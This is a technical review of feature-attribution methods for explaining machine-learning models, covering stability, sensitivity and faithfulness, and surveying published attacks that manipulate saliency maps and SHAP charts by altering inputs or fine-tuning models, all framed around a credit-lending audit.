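# Stable and sensitive attributions: can an explanation resist manipulation and still expose different reasoning in an audited model?

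## Attributions, auditors and the two properties in question

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's output for a single input. An attribution gives each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a line on a loan application) a score for how much it contributed to that output. A saliency map shows these scores as a heatmap over a photograph. The techniques are post hoc, meaning they are applied after the model is trained. People use them because nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from a neural network's millions of parameters.

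Auditors want an attribution that nobody can alter while the model's predictions stay the same, and that changes when the model reasons differently. These properties fit together well under one reading of "nobody can alter it" but conflict under another. The literature often blurs the two readings. Noppel and Wressnegger found in *SoK*, their survey of attacks on explanations, that researchers use the same phrase for quite different notions of robustness.

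### A credit audit

In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must state its "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) recounts that the rule dates from 1976 and that the official commentary calls for reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The US consumer-finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty remains. The rule is partly meant to deter discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, which works only if they can't give an innocent reason in place of a discriminatory one.

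Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a way to write these notices for decisions based on a machine-learning model. Their procedure groups related inputs into factors an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference between their scores among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

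Suppose the lender bought its model from an outside provider, and the provider gives the auditor a chart of these shares for every rejected applicant. The charts might give different reasons for two applicants with nearly identical files. The provider might have trained a model that relies on a proxy for race, then adjusted it until the charts showed income instead. Or the charts might look much the same whatever the model does, and the auditor would have no way of noticing. An auditor who receives heatmaps for an image classifier faces the same problems.

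All of this is realistic. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, list unstable explanations and plausible but misleading ones among the known limits of current techniques. They add that outside providers may be reluctant to explain how their models work, for proprietary reasons. The law also increasingly requires outside audits. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act, as well as research in which providers doctor explanations, or even the outputs that an auditor sees.

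### How the methods compute their scores

Here $f$ is the model with its output reduced to a single number, such as the score for one class, $x$ is an input with $d$ features, and $\Phi(f,x)$ is the attribution. Six methods come up repeatedly.

- The input gradient is $\nabla_x f(x)$, the rate at which the output moves when someone nudges each feature.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. The same averaging works on top of other methods.
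- Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and adds up gradients along the straight line to $x$: $\Phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$. The scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$.
- GradCAM works on convolutional image networks. It takes the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient, sums them and enlarges the result to the size of the image.
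- LIME queries the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the answers. The coefficients are the scores.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. If $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, feature $i$ gets $\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)]$, its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

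Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients in one form. Each method replaces the model with a sum $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The methods differ in how they compute the coefficients, which depend heavily on how "absent" is defined.

Their running example is the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. With the baseline $(1,0)$, integrated gradients gives $(0,1)$. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, is $(1,1)$. The model and prediction are the same throughout, and each attribution correctly describes a different comparison. But a provider who can choose the baseline has some control over the attribution chart.

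### Stability when the input changes

The usual yardstick for the first kind of stability comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution that anyone can cause by moving the input a distance of at most $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi,f,x,r)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

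An attribution has input stability if this number stays small over neighbours $y$ that get the same prediction as $x$. Yeh and colleagues' formula doesn't require the same prediction, but it makes sense to add that condition because, as Noppel and Wressnegger point out, the reasons for "cat" and "dog" should differ, even for two nearly identical pictures on either side of the decision boundary.

A stricter alternative, Lipschitz stability, requires the attribution to change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, however small. Raw gradients fail this requirement in practice because networks with the common ReLU units have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite multiple may exist. Max-sensitivity, by contrast, stays finite as long as the scores do.

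Max-sensitivity is also easy to estimate by sampling random neighbours, but random sampling can only underestimate a maximum. An attacker searches for the worst neighbour, so a good measured score is weak evidence that an attribution will withstand a determined attacker. Ruling out a successful attack requires a certificate, which is a proved bound on the effect of any attack of a given size.

### Stability when the model changes

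Max-sensitivity compares two inputs under one model. A provider can instead keep the input fixed and change the model, and the comparison must then be between models that behave alike. Noppel and Wressnegger measure likeness by the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models predict the same class. They call two models $\epsilon$-agreeing if the models' predictions differ on at most a share $\epsilon$ of inputs.

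The choice of inputs for that share matters a great deal. If two networks compute the same function on every conceivable input, a method such as integrated gradients gives them identical attributions, a property called implementation invariance. But auditors test realistic inputs, which occupy a small region of the input space called the data manifold. Model-change stability therefore means that the attribution changes little when someone alters the model without changing its outputs on realistic data, however much its outputs change off the manifold.

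Sarpong and Commey assume that the two features always have equal values in the real data. The features might be, for example, income and a neighbourhood score that tracks it perfectly. The product model $x_1x_2$ then gives the same output as $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ for every real applicant, but their integrated gradients differ. At $(1,1)$, from the zero baseline, these are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ respectively.

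The difference in attributions helps an auditor who wants to know whether the lender's formula uses the neighbourhood score. It also helps a provider who wants to avoid questions about neighbourhoods, because replacing $x_2^2$ with $x_1^2$ changes the chart without changing any lending decision. An attribution with perfect model-change stability would prevent this, but it would have to give all three models the same map, so it could not show which feature a model uses. Theorems establish how far this conflict extends beyond the two-feature example.

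Real data comes close to the toy case. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) revisits an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news outlet The Markup, using several mimic models that imitate the hidden original. The models make the same predictions, yet the normalised importance of a product's star rating ranges from 0 in one to 0.122 in another. Some of that spread may arise because the comparison uses one importance measure for random forests and another for logistic regressions.

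### Telling two models apart

In that example, the auditor hopes for discriminative sensitivity, which means that attributions differ detectably between models that reach their outputs in different ways. The simplest measure is the distance $\|\Phi(f,x)-\Phi(f',x)\|$, averaged over realistic inputs. A large distance is not enough to show sensitivity, because a method that returns random noise also produces very different attributions for any two models, including two copies of the same one.

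A better test is whether a person or a classifier can identify which model each attribution came from, because they could only guess if the attributions were noise.

Yeh and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. In one training set, the picture and caption always agreed, and the model relied on the picture. In the other, the researchers replaced the picture at random 60% of the time, and the model relied on the caption. Both models were more than 95% accurate on test data. Sixteen people then looked at attributions and said which half the model was using.

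They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 50% with SmoothGrad and 53% with integrated gradients, while guessing would get 50%. Each method got 32 judgements, so the gaps between those three figures amount to one answer each and are not meaningful. All three standard methods failed to convey about the largest difference in reasoning one could plant in an image classifier. A fourth method, which the researchers had optimised for the task, reached 88%. That is encouraging, but they built it by removing exactly the left or the right half of the picture, so it already included the location of the difference. An auditor facing an unknown model wouldn't have that information.

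### Faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's behaviour on the input in question. Yeh and colleagues turn this into a number called infidelity. Draw a random perturbation $I$, subtract it from the input, and compare the change in output that the attribution predicts with the change that actually happens:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{T}\Phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

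Lower values are better. The result depends heavily on the perturbation, as the product model shows. The perturbation $I=(1,1)$ moves the input $(1,1)$ to zero, and the output falls by 1. The integrated gradients attribution $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ predicts a fall of 1, while the gradient $(1,1)$ predicts 2. The perturbation $I=(0.1,0)$ changes one feature slightly, and the output falls by 0.1. The gradient predicts 0.1, while integrated gradients predicts 0.05. So integrated gradients is more faithful for large moves to the baseline, and the gradient is more faithful for small changes.

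Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity and two popular alternatives can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The alternatives, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to a short list of features that supposedly explains a decision. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the listed features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are deleted, so higher is better.

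Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favor different explanations of the same score. Suppose a credit model adds 0.8 to an applicant's risk score if either of two warning flags is up, and 0.2 if a third flag is up. An applicant with all three flags up scores 1. Keeping only flag one lowers the score by 0.2, while keeping only flag three lowers it by 0.8, so sufficiency favors flag one as the explanation. Deleting flag one changes nothing, because flag two still triggers the 0.8, while deleting flag three lowers the score by 0.2, so comprehensiveness favors flag three. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "be faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims, and that the setting has to determine this. They don't conclude that either measure is the right one. In an audit, calling an explanation "faithful" without naming the test therefore tells the reader very little.

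### Why stability alone is worthless

A method that returns the same heatmap for every input and every model has zero max-sensitivity and perfect model-change stability, but it is useless. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation, possibly a nonsensical one, minimises max-sensitivity. Such a method fails on discriminative sensitivity, because the distance between any two models' heatmaps is zero and a classifier can only guess which model produced them.

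Something like this example occurred when Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) tried an audit protocol on malnutrition data from Madagascar in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. They added small random noise to inputs and scored how little the attributions moved, with 1 as the best possible score. SHAP on XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, got 0.978, the highest score of any combination in the study, although SHAP had given every feature an attribution of zero for some inputs.

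The formula could not produce a number for blank maps until the researchers added a tiny constant to each entry. With that constant, two blank maps count as a perfect match. The exact figure matters little because the dataset has only 253 records, but the mechanism would work the same way on a large dataset.

Input stability is still desirable. For a linear model $f(x)=w^{T}x$, the gradient is $w$ at every input, so its max-sensitivity is zero. Its infidelity is also zero for every perturbation, and two models with different weights get different maps. An attribution can therefore be perfectly stable across inputs without being stable across models.

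The same point applies, less strongly, to smoothing. On images of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, so the map became both more stable and more faithful. They claim this only for modest smoothing. Lowering sensitivity without checking infidelity can push an explanation towards a constant, which carries no information about the model.

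### Who attacks, and to what end

Attacks differ in what the attacker wants to happen to the prediction and the explanation. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five goals. The last column below applies them to the credit audit.

| Goal | Prediction | Explanation | In the credit audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | alter | ignore | An applicant edits a file until the model approves it |
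| Explanation-preserving | alter | preserve | The applicant gets approval and the chart still looks as it did before |
| Prediction-preserving | preserve | alter | Every decision stands, but the charts now show income instead of neighbourhood |
| Explanation-only | ignore | alter | Someone wants a different chart, whatever happens to the decision |
| Dual | alter | alter | The applicant gets approval along with a chart that seems to justify it |

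Attacks differ in what the attacker can change, as well as in their goal. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) gives notation for this difference, written here with $\Phi$ for the explanation. An outsider who perturbs inputs replaces $x$ with $x'$ so that $\Phi(f,x)\neq\Phi(f,x')$ while $f(x)\approx f(x')$. A provider who alters the model replaces $f$ with $f'$ so that $\Phi(f,x)\neq\Phi(f',x)$ while $f(x)\approx f'(x)$ across the data. Input stability is a defence against the outsider but not the provider, because it only compares a model with itself, and an adversarial model can produce misleading explanations that are stable.

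Noppel and Wressnegger observe that a defender who enforces stable explanations does part of the work for an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants to change a model's decision but not its explanation. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) demonstrates this danger on classifiers of signals such as heart recordings, which an attacker could push into a wrong decision while keeping the explanation consistent enough to pass an audit. Requiring the explanation to change visibly whenever the predicted class does would suit a dual attacker, who wants to change both. A defender therefore has to decide which attacker to worry about.

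A provider also has a cruder option, which Noppel and Wressnegger call system manipulation. The provider keeps using the biased model to make decisions but computes the explanations on a different model that looks fair. The predictions don't change, and the charts accurately describe a model that makes no decisions. No attribution method protects against this. The auditor has to establish that the charts came from the model that turned the applicants down, and whether that is possible depends on how much access the provider allows.

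## Attack experiments that alter the input

An attacker who can't touch the model can still change the input. In a prediction-preserving attack, the attacker looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that moves the attribution as far as possible without changing the predicted class:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\Phi(f,x),\,\Phi(f,x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{class}(x+\delta)=\mathrm{class}(x)$$

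Here $D$ is some measure of the difference between two attributions, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. Apart from the condition on the class, this is essentially the max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues. The attacker uses gradient ascent on $D$ to find nearby inputs with very different attributions.

### The first attacks

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, set out this problem and tried three versions of $D$. Their top-k attack lowers the scores of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, because people often look there. The targeted attack raises the scores inside a region the attacker chooses. Each attack takes up to 300 small steps and keeps the image with the largest $D$ that still gets the original label.

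To choose how to change the input, the attacker needs the derivative of the attribution, which is already a derivative. A network with ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and give no direction. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the attack on a copy of the network with smooth units, and the attack still worked when they gave the resulting image to the original network.

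One experiment used SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, and 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. The attack changed each pixel by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. It targeted attribution maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes a score backwards through the network layer by layer. In one example, the network correctly recognises a trailer truck, and the attack moves the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck.

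Even in the baseline, where the researchers randomly added 8 to or subtracted 8 from each pixel, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap well below that.

Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise mostly disturbed local areas of the heatmaps and left their overall shape much the same. The shift in a heatmap's centre of mass matched what people perceive better than the overlap did. By that measure, the mass-centre attack did the most visible damage, although its overlap figures were about the same as the top-k attack's. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

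They explain the fragility with the approximation $\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a linear model $H$ is zero, so changing the input does not change the gradient. For a single unit $f(x)=g(w^{T}x)$, the relative change in each score is $w^{T}\delta\,g''/g'$. Setting $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes $w^{T}\delta$ equal to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which grows with the number of features even if the Euclidean length of $w$ is fixed. Small images should therefore be harder to attack than large ones, and the researchers did find the 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images more resistant than ImageNet photographs.

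A single unit can't illustrate the attack, because every score changes by the same factor and the heatmap still looks the same. In that case, the perturbation that most disturbs the scores also most disturbs the prediction. With two layers, the two perturbations can point in different directions. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that fragility of the explanation and fragility of the prediction can be orthogonal, which is why an attacker can change the heatmap without changing the label.

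### Drawing a chosen map

A scrambled heatmap might make an auditor suspicious. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map, pixel by pixel. In their opening example the heatmap spells out the words "this explanation was manipulated". For a target map $h^t$ the attacker minimises

$$\|\Phi(f,x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2$$

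over altered images $x'$. Here $g$ is the full vector of class probabilities, and $\gamma$ sets how strictly it must stay the same. That is a tougher condition than keeping the label, since the model's confidence has to survive too.

The researchers took pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one until its heatmap matched the other's, so that a picture of a dog got the heatmap of a cat. They did this 100 times for each of six attribution methods on VGG-16, a standard image network. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001, so an auditor who watched only the model's outputs would have no reason to suspect manipulation. ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121 gave comparable results.

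### Why a small step can turn the map around

Suppose a model scores an applicant by the larger of two risk measures, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. The gradient is $(1,0)$ at $(1,\,0.99)$ and $(0,1)$ at $(0.99,\,1)$. Changing each feature by 0.01 moves the entire attribution from the first feature to the second, although the score is 1 at both points.

On a graph, the inputs that score exactly 1 form a line with a right-angled corner at $(1,1)$. The gradient is always perpendicular to that line, so going round the corner turns it by 90 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version. The inputs with a given output form a surface, the gradient is perpendicular to the surface, and the surface's curvature determines how fast the gradient turns as the attacker moves along it. Write $n(x)$ for the gradient scaled to length one. Then for two nearby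 points on the surface

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d_g$ is the distance travelled along the surface and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes that the gradient stays away from zero and that the patch of surface is in one piece.

The $\beta$ comes from $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, a rounded version of ReLU that gets sharper as $\beta$ grows. A true ReLU corresponds to infinite $\beta$, where the bound is useless. Distance is a problem as well as curvature. The path along a folded surface can be much longer than the straight line between its ends, so two nearly identical pictures can be far apart when measured along the surface.

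The theorem suggests a defence that leaves the model unchanged but computes its attributions on a copy with softplus units and a $\beta$ of about 1. In the two-measure example, the gradient of the smoothed copy is about $(0.5025,\,0.4975)$ at the first point and $(0.4975,\,0.5025)$ at the second, so the attack has almost no effect on the attribution.

Near the corner, smoothing improves input stability but reduces discriminative sensitivity. At $(1,\,0.99)$ the first measure alone sets the score, and the raw gradient $(1,0)$ reflects that. A model that averages the two measures has the gradient $(0.5,0.5)$ everywhere. Smoothing makes the gradient of the model that takes the larger measure almost the same as that of the averaging model at this point. Further from the corner the two gradients differ again (at $(3,0)$ the smoothed gradient is about $(0.95,\,0.05)$). Dombrowski and colleagues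 found a similar problem with DenseNet-121. At their usual values of $\beta$, the softplus copy's map didn't resemble the original's, and they had to use sharper units to carry out the attack.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested smoothing against an attacker who knows about it by attacking the smoothed maps directly. The manipulated maps ended up further from the attacker's target than without smoothing, for perturbations that were about as visible or slightly more so. Smoothing therefore made the maps more resistant to manipulation, but no one computed the constant $C$ for these networks, so the result is not a certificate.

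SmoothGrad helped about as much as softplus. For a one-layer network, the researchers proved that averaging gradients over a particular noise distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient. For deeper networks, they only observed that the maps look alike. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while softplus needs one.

### Changing the decision under an unchanged map

Some researchers had hoped to use heatmaps as a tamper alarm. An ordinary adversarial image, which makes a classifier give the wrong label, often produces an odd-looking map as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an attack that changes the label and keeps the map. It minimises

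$$\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}\big(f(x'),c_t\big)+\lambda\,\|\Phi(f,x')-m_t\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The first term is small when the model assigns the attacker's chosen class $c_t$, and the second is small when the attribution matches $m_t$, which can be the attribution map of the original image.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, two classifiers and four attribution methods. The methods were plain gradients; CAM, a forerunner of GradCAM; MASK, which searches for a small region whose removal lowers the class score; and RTS, a separate network trained to predict such a region. The attack produced the chosen wrong label in 96% to 100% of attempts.

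The maps were compared by intersection over union, the area two highlighted regions share divided by the total area they cover. With MASK on one of the classifiers, the overlap with the original map was 0.21 after an ordinary attack and 0.65 after the new attack. With RTS, the figures were 0.29 and 0.93. On a competition-winning classifier of skin lesions, the overlap stayed above 0.62 for all four methods.

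An attribution that moves too little helps this attacker. If the map never changes, the second term in the attacker's formula is always zero, and the attacker only has to fool the classifier, which is a solved problem. The two terms conflict when the map has to change along with the prediction.

Integrated gradients scores must add up to the change in output from the baseline. With the same baseline and class, they therefore cannot all stay the same when an attack changes the output. If an attack raises the probability of the class from 0.1 to 0.9, the scores must change by at least 0.8 in total. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this sort, but add that it can be too loose to stop an attack. For example, if the baseline's output is zero, an attack could make every score nine times larger. The scores would still add up correctly, and a heatmap rescaled to its own maximum would look identical.

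Zhang and colleagues made RTS's maps more responsive, which helped, by retraining it with an extra reward for producing different maps on an image and on its attacked version. The retrained version behaved almost as before on untouched images. Its maps changed far more visibly on noisy images that the classifier got wrong, and the maps of attacked images could no longer be mistaken for those of the originals. These changes are compatible with input stability because the prediction had changed too. A defender who makes the maps less responsive to every input change risks removing the changes that signal an altered prediction along with the fragility.

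Comparing several attribution methods is another possible way to detect an attack. Images built to preserve one method's map rarely preserved another's. When Zhang and colleagues tailored an attack to MASK, the RTS maps moved by 0.74 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 under an attack that ignored explanations. An attacker who expects both methods can include both in the attack's formula, but they left that case for later work.

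*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that an attack has to suit the task and the expertise of the people checking the result. A dermatologist who can identify the lesion unaided will spot the wrong label even if the heatmap looks sensible, but many auditors will lack that expertise.

### From photographs to songs and network traffic

Recent experiments have tried the prediction-preserving attack on other kinds of model, with more mixed results than the headline claims suggest. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a family of models that match pictures to text. Their attack, X-Shift, slightly alters an image until the explanation highlights the patches that best match an unrelated word, such as "ground" in a picture of a bench.

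In the main comparison of three CLIP models, predicted probabilities moved by at most 0.004. The overlap between the old and new highlighted patches was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet. It was 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, another photo collection, so most of the highlighted patches there evidently did not change. Calling the explanations "redirected" is therefore fair for ImageNet but exaggerates the change on Flickr30k.

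Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, adapted X-Shift to detectors of machine-made songs and added their own attack. A pixel limit makes little sense for sound, so their attack penalises any part of the perturbation that is too loud for the recording to mask. They attacked GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method related to DeepLIFT, on 100 recordings and three detectors.

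On a standard quality scale with a maximum of 4.5, the altered recordings had median scores between 3.8 and 4.4, while those from a cruder attack scored about 2.8. Software estimated these scores, so the claim that the changes are "inaudible" is a prediction about listeners. The attacker could hide larger changes in dense rock and electronic tracks than in quiet classical ones.

It is harder to say how far the maps moved. The researchers combine the shift in the map with audio quality into one vulnerability score, then report how the detectors and attacks rank on it. A ranking doesn't show whether a map moved slightly or completely. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer was clearly the easiest detector to manipulate, and SpecTTTra was the hardest.

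Tabular data is closer to the credit audit. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) found that SHAP attributions shifted substantially under attack even when a model's overall ability to rank cases changed by only a few percentage points. Individual predictions could still have changed, so this is weaker evidence than results from an attack that holds each prediction fixed.

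Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied random forests and XGBoost on phishing and network-intrusion data. They propose an Explainability Stability Index. If $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ is the average change in the SHAP scores under an attack of size $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

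XGBoost had the lower index on all four datasets, for example 0.111 against 0.287 for the random forest on phishing links. The phishing result is also useful by accident, because XGBoost's attributions drifted even though almost all its predictions held. The attack, ZOO, estimates gradients by changing features slightly and measuring the output, which fails on XGBoost because its output changes in steps. XGBoost's average accuracy was 0.980 under attack and 0.981 without it.

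The index is an odd measure because it divides each model's drift by that model's own maximum. If drift grows linearly, the index is 0.5 whether the scores end up barely changed or reversed. A low value means that most of the eventual drift had already happened at small perturbations. Under a stronger attack, the order of the two models reversed on one dataset, where XGBoost got the better index even though its scores had drifted about ten times as far in absolute terms. That ratio is itself unreliable because the two models' SHAP scores are in different units. Across five random restarts of the original comparison, the random forest scored higher every time on one dataset but only three times on another.

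### Ordinary disturbances

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) measures how attributions change under five image alterations that can occur without an attacker: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brighter exposure, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. It scores the attribution maps for the original and altered images only if the model predicts the same class for both, a condition that earlier benchmarks mostly didn't enforce.

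The suite measures similarity of visual structure, rank correlation across all the scores, and overlap of the top 100 scores. The published rank correlations are rescaled so that 0.5 means no relation. The table below reverses this rescaling for the ImageNet results, which makes some of them look much worse.

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
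| GradCAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP (a gradient-based estimate of SHAP) | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

GradCAM is easily the most stable method in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's test suite, which they say measures stability and not faithfulness. They suggest that GradCAM's coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells, hides small disturbances. The same coarseness could also hide small differences between two models.

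Some of the other figures contradict each other. The share of pairs that kept their prediction reportedly averaged 63.3% on ImageNet, but the highest reported share for any model and dataset was 88.1% under rotation, 0.6% under shifting, 9.0% under brightening, 94.4% under noise and 11.7% under compression. Even a dataset that reached all five maxima would average only about 41%.

On the COCO photo collection, the researchers gave each network a new final layer and did no further training, so "the same prediction" is close to meaningless there. The suite also penalizes a map that follows an object perfectly as the picture rotates, because it compares maps pixel by pixel in their original positions. The ranking of methods is probably sound, since GradCAM's lead is so wide, but the precise scores and retention rates are not a good basis for an audit threshold.

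### Whether the maps were wrong

A successful attack shows that manipulation is possible for that model, method and budget. It doesn't show how often anyone does this, or how often such an input occurs by chance. Most of these attackers had access to the model's gradients and could take hundreds of steps. The random-noise baseline and the stability suite come closer to measuring everyday fragility, and they suggest that the exact list of top pixels is unreliable even without an attacker.

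Ghorbani and colleagues note that the gradient maps in their results are correct both before and after the attack, because each map measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input and the network responds differently at the altered input. In the example with two risk measures, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both correct. On this view, the fragility belongs to the model, and a method that hid it would describe the model's local behaviour less accurately.

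A doctor looking at a heatmap of a scan wants to know which part of the scan supports the diagnosis. Sensitivity to an infinitesimal change answers that question poorly, even on the unaltered scan. To settle whether a manipulated map misleads, researchers can test its faithfulness at the perturbed input. If an attack moves the highlighted region of a truck image to a cloud, for example, they can cover the cloud and see whether the score for "trailer truck" falls. The attack experiments mostly compare maps with other maps instead, so they leave open whether the attacker fooled the attribution method or found an input where the network's reasoning is brittle.

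A provider who chooses the sample files for an audit can include perturbed ones. An auditor can prevent this by using independent data, but that does not protect against a provider who has altered the model, because the misleading maps then appear on unperturbed inputs too.

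## Attack experiments that alter the model

A provider can leave the inputs alone and alter the model instead, as long as the altered model still does its job.

Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes a loose and a strict version of that constraint. The loose version requires the altered model to be about as accurate as the original, while the strict version requires it to make the same predictions. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases. Noppel considers accuracy the more sensible requirement in most situations, and thinks matching predictions matters mainly when the provider replaces a model already in use. But model-change stability concerns models with the same outputs, so an attack that preserves only accuracy is weaker evidence about it.

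### Fine-tuning a network to change its maps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three trained ImageNet classifiers and trained them further with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\mathcal{L}_C(w)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w,w_0)$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights and $w_0$ for their original values. $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_F$ is large when the maps differ from what the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

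In location fooling, the attacker picks a mask $m$ with ones where the map should be bright and zeros elsewhere. The extra term is the average squared distance between the mask and the map of each of the $n$ training images, where $d$ is the number of scores in a map:

$$\mathcal{L}_F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\,\|\Phi(w,x_i)-m\|_2^2$$

The fooled maps highlight the border of the photograph, even when the object is in the middle. Top-k fooling, which has the same aim as Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack, adds a term that sums the absolute scores of the pixels that ranked in the top $k$ per cent under the original weights.

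Heo and colleagues tested the altered networks on 10,000 validation images not used in fine-tuning. They counted a map as fooled if its loss fell below an empirically chosen cut-off. Noppel considers such cut-offs subjective and avoids them, so the percentages below are most useful for comparing rows. The figure in brackets is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, over the whole validation set.

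| Attack and method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, GradCAM | 89% (0.9) | 97% (1.9) | 82% (0.7) |
| Location, layer-wise relevance propagation | 88% (0.6) | 83% (3.1) | 27% (1.9) |
| Top-k, GradCAM | 96% (0.3) | 100% (1.4) | 98% (1.3) |
| Top-k, layer-wise relevance propagation | 96% (0.8) | 62% (2.4) | 54% (2.1) |

GradCAM was the easier of the two to fool in almost every case, despite its steadiness under everyday image disturbances.

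An accuracy loss of one or two points would be hard to notice without the original network. Heo and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the altered network's predictions match the original's, so the share of predictions that changed is unknown, though it must be at least as large as the drop in accuracy.

Another attack was designed to swap the maps for two objects in the same picture, so that the explanation for "African elephant" highlighted a fire engine. With relevance propagation, the swap worked on about 95% of test pictures for VGG19 but almost never for DenseNet121. An attacker's control over the map evidently depends a good deal on the network.

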